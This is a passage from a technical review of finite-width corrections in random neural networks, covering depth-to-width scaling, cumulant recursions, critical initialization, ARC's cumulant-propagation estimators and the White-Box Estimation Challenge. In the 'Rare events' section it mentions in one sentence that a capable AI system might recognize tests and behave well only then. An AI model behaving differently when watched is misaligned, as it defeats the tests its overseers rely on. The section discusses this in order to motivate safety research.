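This argument does not apply when the input weights are random. The cosine network reproduces the free two-point function at every width, but only up to its momentum cutoff. In two or more dimensions, the true two-point function becomes infinite as the two points merge, while a finite sum of neurons with finite variance stays finite. Ferko and Mutchler found finite networks with infinite variance whose two-point functions diverge correctly. Even so, a broad class of finite networks must violate at least one standard requirement of a quantum theory. They usually violate cluster decomposition, which requires distant regions to become independent, or reflection positivity, which allows a random field to describe a quantum system with sensible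 probabilities.

Neither requirement matters for a network that classifies images, so these results limit the use of networks to simulate physics but not the use of field theory to describe networks. Every worked example of a free field has interactions between distant points at finite width, but Ferko and Mutchler know of no general proof that finite width must produce them.

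## How the corrections grow with depth

In a network with one hidden layer of width N, the corrections to the Gaussian limit shrink as 1/N. Each further layer adds a correction and passes on those from the layers below, so the total correction in a deep network depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer can therefore be nearly Gaussian or far from it, depending on its depth.

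### The squared length of the signal

The ratio L/N comes out of a short calculation. Take a deep linear network, meaning φ(z) = z, with N neurons in each of L hidden layers, no biases, and weights of variance 1/N. Let qₗ be the squared length of the activation vector in layer l, divided by N. If we hold layer l − 1 fixed, the activations in layer l are independent Gaussians with variance qₗ₋₁, so

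qₗ = qₗ₋₁ × (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ²

where the uᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The random factor has mean 1 and variance 2/N, because uᵢ² has variance 2. Its second moment is therefore 1 + 2/N. The factors from different layers are independent, so their second moments multiply:

E[q_L²] / E[q_L]² = (1 + 2/N)ᴸ

A ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, so the weights need variance 2/N to keep the average signal constant. Engineers call this He initialization. The random factor becomes (1/N) Σᵢ 2φ(uᵢ)². Each term 2φ(u)² has mean 1 and second moment 4 × 3/2 = 6, hence variance 5, and the result is

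E[q_L²] / E[q_L]² = (1 + 5/N)ᴸ

For large N and L, the two expressions are close to exp(2L/N) and exp(5L/N), so they depend only on the ratio L/N. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N. A single layer of 16 neurons then contributes as much as 16 layers of 256 neurons each.

The logarithm of q_L is a sum of L independent terms, so it behaves like a random walk with one step per layer. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, shows that when N and L grow in proportion, a ReLU network's output on one input becomes a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one (the exponential of a Gaussian). In a ReLU network that is as deep as it is wide, the median of q_L is only about 8% of its mean, because most draws of the weights shrink the signal while rare draws enlarge it enough to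 keep the mean constant.

### When to trust a first-order correction

With N = 256 and L = 32, the ratio L/N is 1/8. The normalized second moment is 1.28 for the linear network and 1.86 for the ReLU network, compared with exactly 1 for an infinitely wide network. The first-order approximations are 1 + 2L/N = 1.25 for the linear network and 1 + 5L/N ≈ 1.63 for the ReLU network, which recover 88% and 73% of the deviation from 1. Adding the second-order term raises the ReLU figure to 95%.

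The excess kurtosis of the output is three times the deviation from 1, since the output is a mixture of Gaussians whose variance is proportional to q_L. This gives 0.85 for the linear network and 2.57 for the ReLU network. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is as far from Gaussian as the deep ReLU network when it is only six neurons wide. With the deep ReLU network's first-order kurtosis, the quartic action from the previous section turns downward at 2.5 standard deviations.

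An experiment in Sho Yaida's *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* suggests where the first-order theory stops working. Yaida fed one MNIST digit to a million random networks at each width, with hidden layers of n and 2n neurons, and compared the distribution of outputs with the first-order prediction. The two agreed well down to about n = 10 for linear networks and n = 30 for ReLU networks. At those widths, the first-order correction to the normalized second moment is nearly the same for both types of network, at 2 × (1/10 + 1/20) = 0.30 for linear and 5 × (1/30 + 1/60) = 0.25 for ReLU. By that standard, the 32-layer linear network (0.25) is near the edge of the reliable range and the ReLU network (0.63) is well outside it.

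The first-order correction becomes inaccurate at smaller depths for higher moments. Roberts and Yaida (2021) calculated all the moments of a deep linear network in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Hanin. The moment of order 2m exceeds its Gaussian value by a factor that approaches exp(m(m − 1)L/N). At L/N = 1/8, the tenth moment is about 12 times its Gaussian value, while the first-order formula gives 3.5. In any finite network, a first-order correction is inaccurate for sufficiently high moments.

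Roberts and Yaida argue that most practical networks have a small enough L/N for the first-order theory to describe them well. How small L/N has to be depends on the activation. For ReLU, based on the numbers above, it has to be small compared with 1/5. They also found that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allow larger ratios.

### The recursion for the fourth cumulant

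For most activations, the random factor at each layer depends on the strength of the incoming signal, so one cannot simply multiply the factors. Yaida derived a recursion that handles any activation. In *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, Hanin (2021) credits this work as the first systematic method for corrections at arbitrary depth and width. Earlier results covered only particular quantities in linear and ReLU networks.

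Consider a single input. Let K⁽ˡ⁾ be the variance from the infinite-width kernel recursion, and let V⁽ˡ⁾ be one third of the fourth cumulant after l hidden layers. As in the one-layer case, V is the variance of C, the random variance that the output has once the layers below are fixed. To first order in 1/N,

V⁽ˡ⁾ = (σ_w⁴/N) Var[φ(u)²] + χ² V⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, with χ = dK⁽ˡ⁾/dK⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Here u is Gaussian with variance K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and V⁽⁰⁾ = 0 because the first preactivations are exactly Gaussian. The first term is the new fluctuation that arises because layer l averages φ² over only N neurons. The second term is the fluctuation inherited from earlier layers. If the variance entering a layer is too high by a small amount δ, the variance leaving it is too high by χδ, and squaring this gives χ²V⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾.

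For ReLU with He initialization, χ = 1 and K stays constant, so each layer adds 5K²/N to V. After L layers, V = 5LK²/N and the excess kurtosis is 15L/N.

All the neurons in a layer inherit the same δ, so they tend to be large or small together. This shared fluctuation is an interaction between neurons, and it disappears at infinite width. With several inputs, the recursion has the same two parts, but V depends on two pairs of inputs, and the inherited term sums over all the ways errors in the lower kernel can affect the next one.

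Depth also changes the average variance, which does not depend on width in a network with one hidden layer. If K⁽ˡ⁾ is a curved function of K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, fluctuations in K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ shift the average of K⁽ˡ⁾ by ½ (d²K⁽ˡ⁾/dK⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾²) V⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. For a ReLU network and one input, the function is a straight line, so the shift is zero. Activations that level off, such as erf and tanh, make the function concave, so the average variance is smaller at finite width.

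### Critical initialization

The kernel recursion applies the same function at every layer, so small errors in the weight variance compound. A ReLU network without biases multiplies the signal's variance by σ_w²/2 per layer. Over 32 layers, the variance shrinks by a factor of about four billion if σ_w² = 1 and grows by the same factor if σ_w² = 4. Gradients pass back through the same layers and shrink or explode in the same way, which makes training fail.

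A critical initialization avoids this. It requires a variance K* that the recursion leaves unchanged, and two factors that equal 1 at that variance. Setting the first factor, χ, to 1 ensures that a small deviation from K* neither shrinks nor grows exponentially with depth. The second, χ_⊥ = σ_w² E[φ̇(u)²], is the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs.

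For ReLU, σ_w² = 2 with no biases satisfies both conditions at every K*. For tanh, the solution is σ_w² = 1 with no biases and K* = 0. The variance of the tanh network decays toward zero, but only as 1/(2L), so it is about 0.016 after 32 layers. Critical initialization controls the average signal but does little to reduce the fluctuations around it. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, the ratio (1 + 5/N)ᴸ is the same for every σ_w².

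An engineer can adjust only σ_w² and σ_b² to keep infinitely many cumulants from growing exponentially with depth. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses Feynman diagrams to show why these two parameters are enough. A small change in one layer's fourth cumulant is multiplied by two factors of χ in the next layer, as in the recursion above, and a change in the 2k-th cumulant is multiplied by k factors. With several inputs, χ becomes a function of two pairs of inputs, but the pattern is the same. So if small changes in the kernel are not amplified from layer to layer, neither are small changes in the higher cumulants. The paper shows that critical initialization meets this condition for ReLU-like and tanh-like activations, to leading order in 1/N. The cumulants still grow with depth, but as powers of L instead of exponentially.

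Their method also fixes a problem with the action for a whole layer. The quartic term contains a sum over pairs of neurons, and in a layer of N neurons this sum can be large enough to cancel the factor of 1/N in front of it. Yaida avoided the problem by considering only a fixed number of outputs. Banta and colleagues instead add auxiliary variables, which physicists call ghosts, whose contributions cancel the large sums exactly.

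### What mathematicians have proved

Yaida's derivation and the book follow the standards of rigor of theoretical physics, while Hanin supplied mathematical proofs for fully connected networks. At fixed depth, the 2k-th cumulant of the outputs is at most of order 1/N^(k−1), the same power as with one hidden layer, and the odd cumulants vanish. The same bounds hold for derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The main step is showing that neurons in a layer depend on one another so weakly that averages over them fluctuate about as much as averages over independent neurons. To leading order, the recursion for each cumulant involves only cumulants of the same or lower order, so one can solve the recursions in sequence.

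Hanin solved the first three of these recursions for tanh-like activations at critical initialization. Divided by the matching power of the variance, the fourth cumulant grows like L/N, the sixth like (L/N)² and the eighth like (L/N)³. The excess kurtosis is about 2L/N, compared with 6L/N for linear networks and 15L/N for ReLU. Tanh compresses strong signals more than weak ones, which damps part of every fluctuation.

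These results do not strictly cover the case where N and L grow together, because their error terms can depend on depth in an unspecified way. The log-normal formula covers this case for ReLU. Hanin conjectured that every critically initialized network has a limiting distribution of this kind, set by L/N and the type of activation.

The ratio L/N also controls how unevenly gradients vary across the weights. Gradient descent usually applies one learning rate to a whole layer, which works badly if some weights have far larger gradients than others. For tanh-like networks, Hanin proved that the variance of the squared gradients across first-layer weights, divided by the square of their mean, is proportional to 1 + (8/3)L/N to leading order. At L/N = 1/8, depth raises this spread by a third, and at L/N = 3 it would multiply it by nine.

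Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied Θ(x, x), the NTK of an input with itself, in random ReLU networks. They proved that E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² lies between two constant multiples of exp(5L/N). If depth grows in proportion to width and L/N is large enough, the kernel stays random even as the width goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it establishes the exponential growth but not the size of the fluctuations at a given L/N, such as 1/8.

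The kernel also moves during training. For one gradient step on a single example, Hanin and Nica found an average relative change of order

(L²/(Nd)) exp(5L/N)

times the learning rate, where d is the number of input dimensions. At fixed depth this falls like 1/N, in agreement with the counting rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari. If N, L and d all grow in proportion, it does not vanish, which opens the way to feature learning at order L/N.

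### How far signals travel

Away from critical initialization, the difference between a network's representations of two inputs grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. The correlation length is the number of layers over which this difference changes by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. It diverges at the critical point, and networks much deeper than their correlation length are hard to train.

In the erf network from the first section, with σ_w² = 1, the variance settles at K* ≈ 0.142, where χ_⊥ ≈ 1.017. The squared distance between two nearly identical inputs therefore grows by 1.7% per layer, which corresponds to a correlation length of about 60 layers and puts the network slightly on the chaotic side. The critical value for erf is σ_w² = π/4 ≈ 0.785, below which the signal decays to zero.

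Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, calculated how finite width changes the correlation length. They treated depth as time and derived a single action for the signal's whole passage through the network. The action also covers recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. They then summed two infinite families of Feynman diagrams with closed loops. One family gives a correction of order L/N. The other family's correction is of order one and remains at infinite width, because they started from a mean-field approximation whose correlations already differ from those given by the central limit theorem.

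Both corrections change the correlation length, but neither appears to move the critical point. This was surprising because earlier experiments had found the critical point away from its infinite-width prediction. The result is weak evidence because the sums converge only when the weight variance is small enough, and the calculation breaks down at the critical point. Grosvenor and Jefferson advise scepticism for the same reason.

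### Layers as a renormalization-group flow

In physics, the renormalization group describes how a theory changes with scale. One averages over the short-distance fluctuations of a field, finds the action for what remains, and repeats. The flow is the change in the action's couplings over these steps.

The layer recursion has the same form as a renormalization group flow, with depth in place of scale. Averaging over the neurons of one layer gives the action for the next, and K and V determine its couplings. The flow starts at the first layer, which is exactly Gaussian. Critical initialization places the network at a fixed point where small changes neither grow nor shrink exponentially, and the coupling V/K² grows slowly, in proportion to L/N.

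Roberts and Yaida call this "representation group flow" and consider the parallel complete, with deeper layers holding coarser information. The equations match, but the coarsening is less literal than in physics, where the flow averages over part of a field and leaves fewer variables. A network replaces each layer with a new one that can be just as wide, and it never merges neighbouring pixels. Random layers do lose information about differences between inputs. In a critical ReLU network, the correlation between any two inputs of equal length approaches 1 with depth, and Hanin gives the remaining gap as proportional to 1/L². But random weights shrink these differences whether or not a task depends on them.

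In the layer recursion, the coupling changes because the distribution of the signal changes from one layer to the next. By contrast, a flow in the scale of the inputs, like the one Halverson and colleagues measured by varying the cutoff Λ, leaves the network unchanged.

One can also build a flow in the scale of the data, at fixed depth, by averaging over the kernel eigenfunctions that cannot be learned from P examples. The effective noise T_eff from the first section then flows, falling toward T as P increases.

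## Estimating one network's average output from its weights

The field theories above fix the inputs and average over random weights, so they describe a typical network rather than a particular one. Describing a particular network requires fixing its weights and averaging over random inputs. Physicists call this a quenched average, and call an average over the weights an annealed one.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, studied the quenched problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are fully connected networks with N inputs, N outputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, no biases, and random weights of variance 2/N. The input is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. An algorithm receives the weights and must return the average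 of each output over these inputs.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the average output can be computed exactly. The preactivation wᵢ·x is Gaussian with standard deviation |wᵢ|, so the neuron's average activation is |wᵢ|/√(2π), and the network's average output is the sum of these averages weighted by the output weights. From the second hidden layer on, each preactivation is a sum of rectified, correlated variables, and the average activation has no closed form.

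The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on S random inputs and averages the outputs. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by S, and each run takes about N² multiplications per layer.

For fixed weights, a neuron's values are generally skewed across inputs, so the third cumulant is the first correction to the Gaussian. In the earlier sections, averaging over random weights removed the skewness.

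### Pushing cumulants through the layers

ARC researchers introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. The method tracks the distribution of each layer's activations through its cumulants, up to a chosen order K, without running the network on any input. With K = 1 it tracks only the means, K = 2 adds the covariances, and K = 3 adds a third cumulant for every triple of neurons.

At the input, all the means are zero, the covariance matrix is the identity and every higher cumulant is zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the cumulants by an exact rule, for example

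κ[zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ] = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ[x_a, x_b, x_c]

where the sum runs over a, b and c.

The activation function is where the approximation comes in. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials (1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on), which are orthogonal under a Gaussian. The coefficients are c_k = E[φ He_k], where He_k is the polynomial of degree k and the average is over a Gaussian. For a preactivation with variance 1, the first corrections to the average activation are

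E[φ] ≈ c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24

For a ReLU whose preactivation has mean m, c₃ is −m times the Gaussian density at m. When m = 1, a skewness of 0.4 lowers the average activation from 1.083 to 1.067.

Covariances have a similar series. If two ReLU preactivations are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, their activations have covariance

Σ_{k≥1} c_k² ρᵏ/k! = 0.250ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

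Higher cumulants require longer sums, which Wu and colleagues organize with diagrams. The algorithm truncates each sum, passes the results to the next weight matrix, and repeats until it reaches the output. The first cumulants there are the estimated averages.

### Why repeated neurons break the truncation

Two different neurons in a random network of large width N typically have a correlation of about 1/√N, or 0.06 at N = 256. The first term of the series is then about 2% too small, and the error shrinks as the network widens.

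A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so ρ = 1 at any width. For ρ = 1, the first term gives 0.25, but the correct value is 0.341. The next layer sums N of these variances, each multiplied by a squared weight of about 2/N, so the errors add up to a fixed fraction of the total however wide the network is. The same problem affects any higher cumulant in which a neuron appears twice, such as κ[h_a, h_a, h_b].

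The remedy is to expand each power of the activation function as a function in its own right. For the variance, one expands φ², whose average is exactly 1/2, and subtracts the squared mean, 1/(2π), to get 0.341. Likewise, one first computes κ[h_a², h_b], for which a short series is accurate because it involves two different, weakly correlated neurons. Wu and colleagues call these quantities power cumulants, and exact algebra converts them into ordinary cumulants.

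When K is odd, the algorithm also needs one extra number, a sum over the cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons appear in pairs. For K = 1, this is the total variance of the layer. Without it, the method could not estimate how widely the next layer's preactivations spread, which affects a ReLU's average output. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

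### Run time and the theorems

The basic algorithm takes about LN^(K+1) steps and has a mean squared error of order 1/N^K at fixed depth. A full table of third cumulants has N³ entries, about 17 million at N = 256. For K ≥ 3, factorizing the highest-order table into about N^(K−1) numbers cuts the run time by a factor of N without changing the answer, though the run time then grows like L² instead of L.

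Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about how long their algorithms take to reach a target mean squared error ε², averaged over random weights. Both apply to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations, and both assume that ε² shrinks no faster than some power of 1/N. The basic algorithm takes O(N²/ε²) time, the same as sampling. If ε² is also of order 1/N² or smaller, the factorized algorithm takes only O(N/ε²) time, a factor of N faster than sampling.

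ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover it, although Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to general activations. It is an open problem whether any such method can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when width stays fixed and the target error goes to zero.

For the dependence on depth, they conjecture that the mean squared error divided by the variance of the output is at most c_K(L/N)^K, where c_K depends only on K. The same ratio L/N controls the corrections in deep random networks.

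If the error follows this bound, raising K by one beyond K = 3 divides it by about N/L and multiplies the compute by N. Using N times as much compute for sampling would divide the error by N. Each extra order therefore raises the cumulant method's error, relative to that of sampling with equal compute, by a factor of about L, ignoring constants. A cumulant method can need far less compute than sampling in a shallow network and still need more than sampling to reach high accuracy in a deeper one.

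### Tests at width 256

The experiments fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, with five random seeds for each setting. They used about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages and compared methods by number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the factorized versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

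Quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with more evenly spread ones, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU. The error followed 1/N^K in wide networks, but in narrow ones raising K sometimes increased the error.

The method looks somewhat better when measured by operation counts than by running time. Its code often takes longer to run than sampling does, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to the code not being optimized for real hardware.

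### Rare events

ARC studies this problem because catastrophic outputs can be too rare to show up in tests. If a dangerous event has probability p, sampling S inputs gives an estimate of p with a relative error of about 1/√(pS). Once p falls below 1/S, guessing zero is more accurate. Training has the same weakness, because the event may never occur on the sampled inputs, and gradient descent then won't train the network to avoid it. More tests may not help if a capable system recognizes them and behaves well. A method that works from the weights does not need the event to occur in a sample.

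To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation of a network with a threshold that outputs 1 if the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, including the threshold layer. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, and sampling with that much arithmetic was useless below a probability of about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant estimate had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every other method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

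The estimates are differentiable, so they can also replace the sampled loss in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They suspect that accuracy suffered because the imitating network was no longer random once training began. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models on MNIST with a similar method that tracked means and covariances.

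Real safety questions are much harder than these tests, which assume Gaussian inputs and a danger that a formula can define. Training also creates structure in the weights that low-order cumulants can miss.

ARC's wider programme depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that, for any computation with random inputs, some estimator based on the computation's mechanism does at least as well as sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such an estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. About six months into their work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and they verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. The stronger claim is therefore very likely false, but the counterexample does not affect the original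 principle.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". Phase 1 of the contest used ReLU networks of width 256 and depth 32, so L/N was 1/8. Entrants had to estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer and could use any method, including sampling.

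The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. Lower scores were better. The budget was equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network.

The best methods in this phase "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey (jamesrahenry, 2026), collected results from the public leaderboard after the top two entries, whose accuracy no published method could explain, had disappeared from it. Prizes depend on a separate run with new networks, so the public scores are only a guide to the final ranking.

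| Phase 1 method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread inputs with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling that skips inactive neurons (Team SOX) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling, full budget | about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cumulants with a compressed fourth order (Team Puffi) | 27 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cumulants with learned corrections (Pepper) | 150 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 × 10⁻⁷ |

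Several of the strongest entries used the fact that the networks have no biases. Doubling the input of such a ReLU network doubles its output, so the average over input lengths can be computed exactly and only the average over directions has to be estimated. These teams ran the network on up to 66,048 directions, built from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular vectors and their opposites. Team Puffi found that using the full set gave about a third of the error of using independent random inputs.

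Team Puffi's best entry also used cumulants, but only in the early layers. It compared the analytic averages at layer 9 with those from its chosen inputs, estimated how the difference would carry through to the last layer, and subtracted part of it. This reduced the final error by 18%.

### Why cumulants lost at depth 32

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) worked with Anthropic's Claude models and diagnosed one of the losing cumulant methods in detail. Pepper tested the estimator by replacing some of its computed quantities with their true values.

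When Pepper supplied the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron to a simple version of the estimator, the error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. So the formula for a neuron's average activation is still accurate at depth 32 with only its first two corrections. The neurons' distributions at that depth are only moderately non-Gaussian, with a median absolute skewness of 0.43 and a median excess kurtosis of 0.37.

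Carrying the full table of third cumulants through 32 layers would use 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget, so Pepper kept only an N × N slice of it, κ[z_a, z_a, z_b], which used about 1.5% of the budget. In the deeper layers, this slice explained about 50% of the variation in the true values, compared with 93% for a calculation using the full table.

| Pepper's tests | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
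| Means and covariances only | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Submitted estimator | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With the true third-cumulant slice | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo at equal arithmetic | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With true means and covariances at every layer | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With true means and covariances, the method would beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7, though the tests with true values used a closely related version of the estimator. The submitted version lost to quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 3.9, and to a sampler that skips neurons that never fire by a factor of 7.9.

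Pepper attributes the full table's failure to how much of the budget it used under the contest's rules, but this explains only part of the gap with Team Puffi's best entry. A research version with the full table had an error of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, ten times that of Team Puffi's entry, which used about half the budget. Even if the table had used none of the budget, the minimum multiplier of 0.1 would have given it a score of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice Team Puffi's.

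The rest of the gap comes from truncation errors, which build up over all 32 layers because critical initialization does not damp them. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports one entrant's measurements of this effect in ARC's own K = 3 code. As depth doubled from 4 to 8, then 16, then 32, the error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. Under the conjectured (L/N)³ scaling, each doubling would multiply the error by 8, so the last increase was larger than conjectured. The K = 4 code ran out of memory.

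The expansion itself also has limited accuracy. Another entrant supplied exact moments at the last layer and found that the error fell to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at fourth order, then rose when higher orders were added. Series that improve for a few terms and then get worse are common in perturbation theory. But this minimum error is less than a tenth of the error of Team Puffi's best entry, so it did not determine how accurate the cumulant methods were.

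### A wider, shallower network

For Phase 2, the organizers changed the network to width 1,024 and depth 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the depth-to-width ratio L/N from 1/8 to 1/64, which should reduce the K = 3 error by a factor of about 500 if the conjectured formula holds.

Cumulant methods did far better. In September, the solo entrant 504aldo published a K = 3 estimator in *Everything we tried* that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard at the time. Its error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, and it used a quarter of the budget. It scored about 200 times better than the best sampling methods 504aldo tried on the same networks.

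The original K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. 504aldo reduced this by combining matrix products, compressing the contributions from much earlier layers, and using a faster matrix multiplication algorithm. An approximation to part of the fourth cumulant, with one fitted number per layer, halved the error with almost no extra computation.

Carrying the contributions from early layers took a lot of computation, but keeping only those from the four most recent layers made the error about 50 times larger. The leading entries at the time had slightly lower errors and used only about 15% of the budget, but the teams had not published their methods.

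## Perturbation theory for trained networks

An infinitely wide network with standard scaling fits its labels without changing its hidden layers. At finite width, fitting the labels changes these layers, and perturbation theory gives the size of the change to first order in 1/N. The calculation is simplest for Bayesian learning.

### The posterior at order 1/N

Take one hidden layer. For fixed hidden weights, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance C(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′), which averages to K and varies by about 1/√N from draw to draw. Bayesian learning favours draws for which the labels are more probable. If C also stands for the P × P matrix of its values on the training inputs, the logarithm of that probability is

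ln p(y | C) = −½ yᵀ(C + T·I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(C + T·I) + constant

Over such a small range of C, this function is nearly a straight line. Weighting a distribution by the exponential of a straight line shifts its mean by the covariance times the slope, so after training the average hidden kernel is

⟨C(x, x′)⟩ = K(x, x′) + ½ Σ_μν Cov[C(x, x′), C(x_μ, x_ν)] (r_μ r_ν − [(K + T·I)⁻¹]_μν)

with r = (K + T·I)⁻¹ y. The covariance is (1/N){E[φφ′φ_μφ_ν] − K(x, x′)K(x_μ, x_ν)}, the same average that appears in the fourth cumulant. A network can therefore adapt its kernel only as far as the kernel already varied before training. Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, reach the same conclusion for deep networks: larger fluctuations in the prior allow stronger adaptation to the data.

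The prediction shifts too. To first order, the quartic term in the action changes the mean at a new input x₀ by minus its covariance with f(x₀) in the infinite-width posterior. In Wick's theorem, f(x₀) pairs with one of the four factors in that term. The remaining three can all take their mean values, which gives a contribution cubic in the labels, or two of them can pair up, which gives a linear one. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, obtained

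δf(x₀) = (1/6) Σ κ̃₄(x₀, x_α, x_β, x_γ) (r_α r_β r_γ − 3 [(K + T·I)⁻¹]_αβ r_γ)

where the sum runs over all choices of three training inputs. To get κ̃₄, treat κ₄ as a function of x₀, predict it by Gaussian process regression from its values on the training inputs, and subtract the prediction.

The ReLU network from the earlier sections makes a small example. With one training input, K = 0.5, T = 0.1 and N = 100, the two formulas give these values at that input:

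| Label | Hidden kernel (0.5 at infinite width) | Prediction at infinite width | Prediction at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.507 | 0.833 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 1.667 | 1.688 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 2.500 | 2.604 |

The kernel rises when y² is above K + T = 0.6, the variance that the Gaussian prior assigns to a noisy label, but the prediction moves toward the label only when y² is above 3(K + T) = 1.8. For a label of 1, y² lies between these thresholds, so the kernel rises but the prediction moves away from the label. The network fits a fraction C/(C + T) of the label, and because this function is concave in C, random variation in C lowers its average. For this label, that reduction is larger than the increase from the higher kernel.

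Tripling the label from 1 to 3 multiplies the prediction by 3.14, whereas Gaussian process regression, which is linear in the labels, would multiply it by exactly 3. The posterior variance now also depends on the labels, through a correction quadratic in r.

### Noisy gradient descent as a sampler

Naveh and colleagues tested these formulas with Langevin training, the noisy form of gradient descent from the first section. With step size η, weight decay g and training error E = ½ Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)², each step changes the weights by

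Δw = −η(g w + ∇E) + √(2Tη) ξ

where ξ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. For small η, the weights eventually settle into the distribution

P(w) ∝ exp(−g|w|²/2T) × exp(−E/T)

The first factor is a Gaussian with variance T/g, the distribution from which the untrained network is drawn. The second is the likelihood of the labels with noise variance T. Their product is the Bayesian posterior. If the weights absorb the prefactor 1/√N, their variance must fall as 1/N, so the weight decay must grow in proportion to N.

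The argument assumes that training explores the whole distribution. Naveh and colleagues could not prove this, but they needed it only for the average output. In their runs, the outputs became uncorrelated with their past values much faster than the weights did.

They trained networks with one hidden layer on a quadratic function of inputs from a sphere, with too few examples to learn it fully. This made the test harder to pass by accident, since any two methods that both learn the target agree. Above a width N of about 500, the squared difference between the network's average output and the Gaussian process fell as 1/N², as expected if the leading correction is of order 1/N. For quadratic activations, including the correction reduced it by more than another factor of ten. Below a width of about 100, the correction made the prediction worse.

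The correction may also explain why some finite convolutional networks outperform their Gaussian processes. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image. If it doesn't average over positions before its output, its kernel in the infinite-width limit is the same as that of a network with separate weights at each position, so the benefit of sharing disappears. Novak and colleagues found that finite convolutional networks without this averaging beat their Gaussian process by about 17% in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Naveh and colleagues showed that the fourth cumulant differs between shared and separate weights. They also trained a convolutional network with noisy gradients on CIFAR-10, and it beat its Gaussian process at finite width and approached it as the number of channels grew. They compared this network with the uncorrected Gaussian process, so the experiment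 doesn't show how much of the gap the first-order term accounts for.

Unlike this procedure, ordinary training estimates the gradient from small random batches, which adds noise that depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others. It also uses larger steps, which often improve accuracy for reasons outside the theory.

### Hidden kernels in deeper networks

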